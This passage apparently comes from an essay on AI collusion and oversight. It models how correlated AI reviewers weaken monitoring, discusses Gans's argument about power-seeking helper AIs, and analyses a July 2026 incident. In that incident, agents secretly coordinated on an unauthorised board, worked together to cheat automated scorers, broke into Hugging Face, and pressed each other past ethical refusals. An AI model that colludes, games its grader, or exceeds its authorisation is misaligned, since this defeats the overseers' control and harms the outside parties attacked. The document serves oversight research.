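Larger groups don't always favour the operators, however. A commenter noted that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies. Suppose a plot needs five members, and each person has a 30% chance of being willing to join. A group of 10 contains enough willing members 15% of the time, and a group of 50 almost always does. Large groups are safer only if the plot needs everyone, or if anyone who refuses to join reports it.

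### Ten reviewers or ten copies

The calculation for large groups also assumes that their members decide separately. Suppose ten reviewers see the same misconduct, and each reports it with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports it is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

If the ten reviewers are copies that always decide alike, either all of them report it or none does. The probability that none does is 0.8, the same as with a single reviewer.

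Real reviewers would probably fall between these extremes. Let $c$ be the probability that something makes all $n$ of them decide alike, such as a flaw in their shared training or a message that persuades them all. Otherwise they decide independently. The probability of silence is then

$$0.8c + (1-c)\,0.8^{n}.$$

| Reviewers | Always independent | Alike 10% of the time | Alike 50% of the time | Always alike |
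|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Two independent reviewers are better than a hundred copies of one reviewer. Adding reviewers cannot bring the probability of silence below $0.8c$, so once a group has about ten members, an operator gains more by making them less alike than by adding more. Drexler accepts that operators should often count several copies as one source of information. Even different models may be less independent than they look, because developers train them on much of the same text.

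Aligning one model well can help as much as assembling a varied group of reviewers. Ten copies of a model that always act alike and report with probability 0.9 are all silent 10% of the time, about as often as ten independent reviewers that each report with probability 0.2.

These figures also assume that operators act on a single report. If they act only when at least six of the ten independent reviewers report a problem, they will act 0.6% of the time instead of 89%. But acting on every report means more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly accuses an innocent system in 1% of cases, ten independent reviewers will produce at least one false alarm in nearly 10% of cases, and busy operators may start to ignore reports.

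### Would a superintelligence trust its own helpers?

Economics offers a reason why strong systems might not trust each other. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over all the world's resources to do it. Gans places this AI in a model economy where anyone can seize everything that a weaker agent owns. The AI begins with no power to seize anything, and he makes two assumptions about how it could gain some:

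1. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip maker would then face the same control problem as its human makers. Its power-seeking helper would be stronger than it and have a different goal, so the helper would take all the resources it uses for paperclips, and paperclip production would stop. A superintelligence that foresaw this would never switch the helper on. It could still create research systems, which have no power to take anything from it. On this argument, it stays weak and has to trade for resources.

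The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Gans accepts that the control problem would return if an AI could improve itself directly without changing its goal, because it wouldn't need a dangerous helper. To the objection that a superintelligence could give its helper the right goal, he replies that a helper told to gather power, hand it over and stop might never be certain that it had finished, and so might keep gathering power. That is plausible, but a superintelligence might be much better than people at solving this problem.

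The result also depends on the helper being certain to rebel. Suppose the AI can make 1 million paperclips safely, or 1 billion if it creates a helper that stays loyal. Even if it expects the helper to rebel 99% of the time, creating one yields an average of $0.01 \times 1$ billion $= 10$ million paperclips, ten times the safe option. An AI that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would therefore create the helper.

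The model doesn't allow agents to form coalitions, so it can't show whether several strong systems would collude. It does give some support to Drexler's preference for variety, because a strong system has much more reason to fear a system with different goals than a copy that shares its goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed that general models can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to. OpenAI had given each agent its own cybersecurity exercise and meant it to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

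Many of the agents had exercises they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents worked together on ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would reject them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

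Each agent had its own exercise and its own score, with no shared reward. They still shared their findings, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would inform the others. Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding. One agent acted much like an orchestrator, sending about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Separate rewards were therefore not enough to prevent cooperation. However, the agents' interests did not conflict, because one agent's success did not harm the others.

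Some agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Agents could also change each other's decisions. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. In another case, the group dropped a plan to email a real person for access to data after agents objected.

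The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. OpenAI concludes that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

The conditions in July can be compared with Drexler's list.

| Feature of the group | July 2026 | Effect on collusion, by Drexler's list |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,200 agents | Harder |
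| Effect of a refusal | The others carried on | Easier |
| Similarity | Mostly copies of one model | Easier |
| Communication | Forbidden, but the agents found a way | Easier |
| Interaction | Repeated over several days | Easier |
| Knowledge | Agents could read each other's messages | Easier |

A single internal research model carried out most of the activity. According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. The incident therefore fits Drexler's account of when systems collude. But it counts against his claim that operators can "readily" avoid those conditions, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents from communicating and failed.

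The incident also provides some evidence for using checkers outside the group. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these exercises. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had improved that version using what it learned from the incident, so it might do less well on something new. Alerts also help only if people act on them. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

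The findings are limited partly because Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes every removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether the behaviour they studied was part of a wider pattern. The agents they studied had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used with ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems.

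The general models in the incident could work together because they could read a message from an unfamiliar sender, understand it and take up a new task. A narrow system such as a warehouse cart can't do any of these things, and adding more carts wouldn't change that, so the incident isn't evidence about narrow systems.

It also does not show what superintelligent systems would do. Yudkowsky expects such systems to cooperate because they would predict one another accurately and see that they would all gain. The agents in July cooperated by reading each other's messages, misjudged what they stood to gain, and were mostly trying to fool a scorer rather than the people in charge. Much stronger systems might cooperate more skilfully or see more clearly when their interests conflict.

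Nobody had assigned any of these agents to watch the others, so the incident doesn't test Drexler's proposal either. Researchers could test it on today's models by having some agents audit the others and counting how often the auditors report misconduct, first with copies of one model and then with models from different developers.
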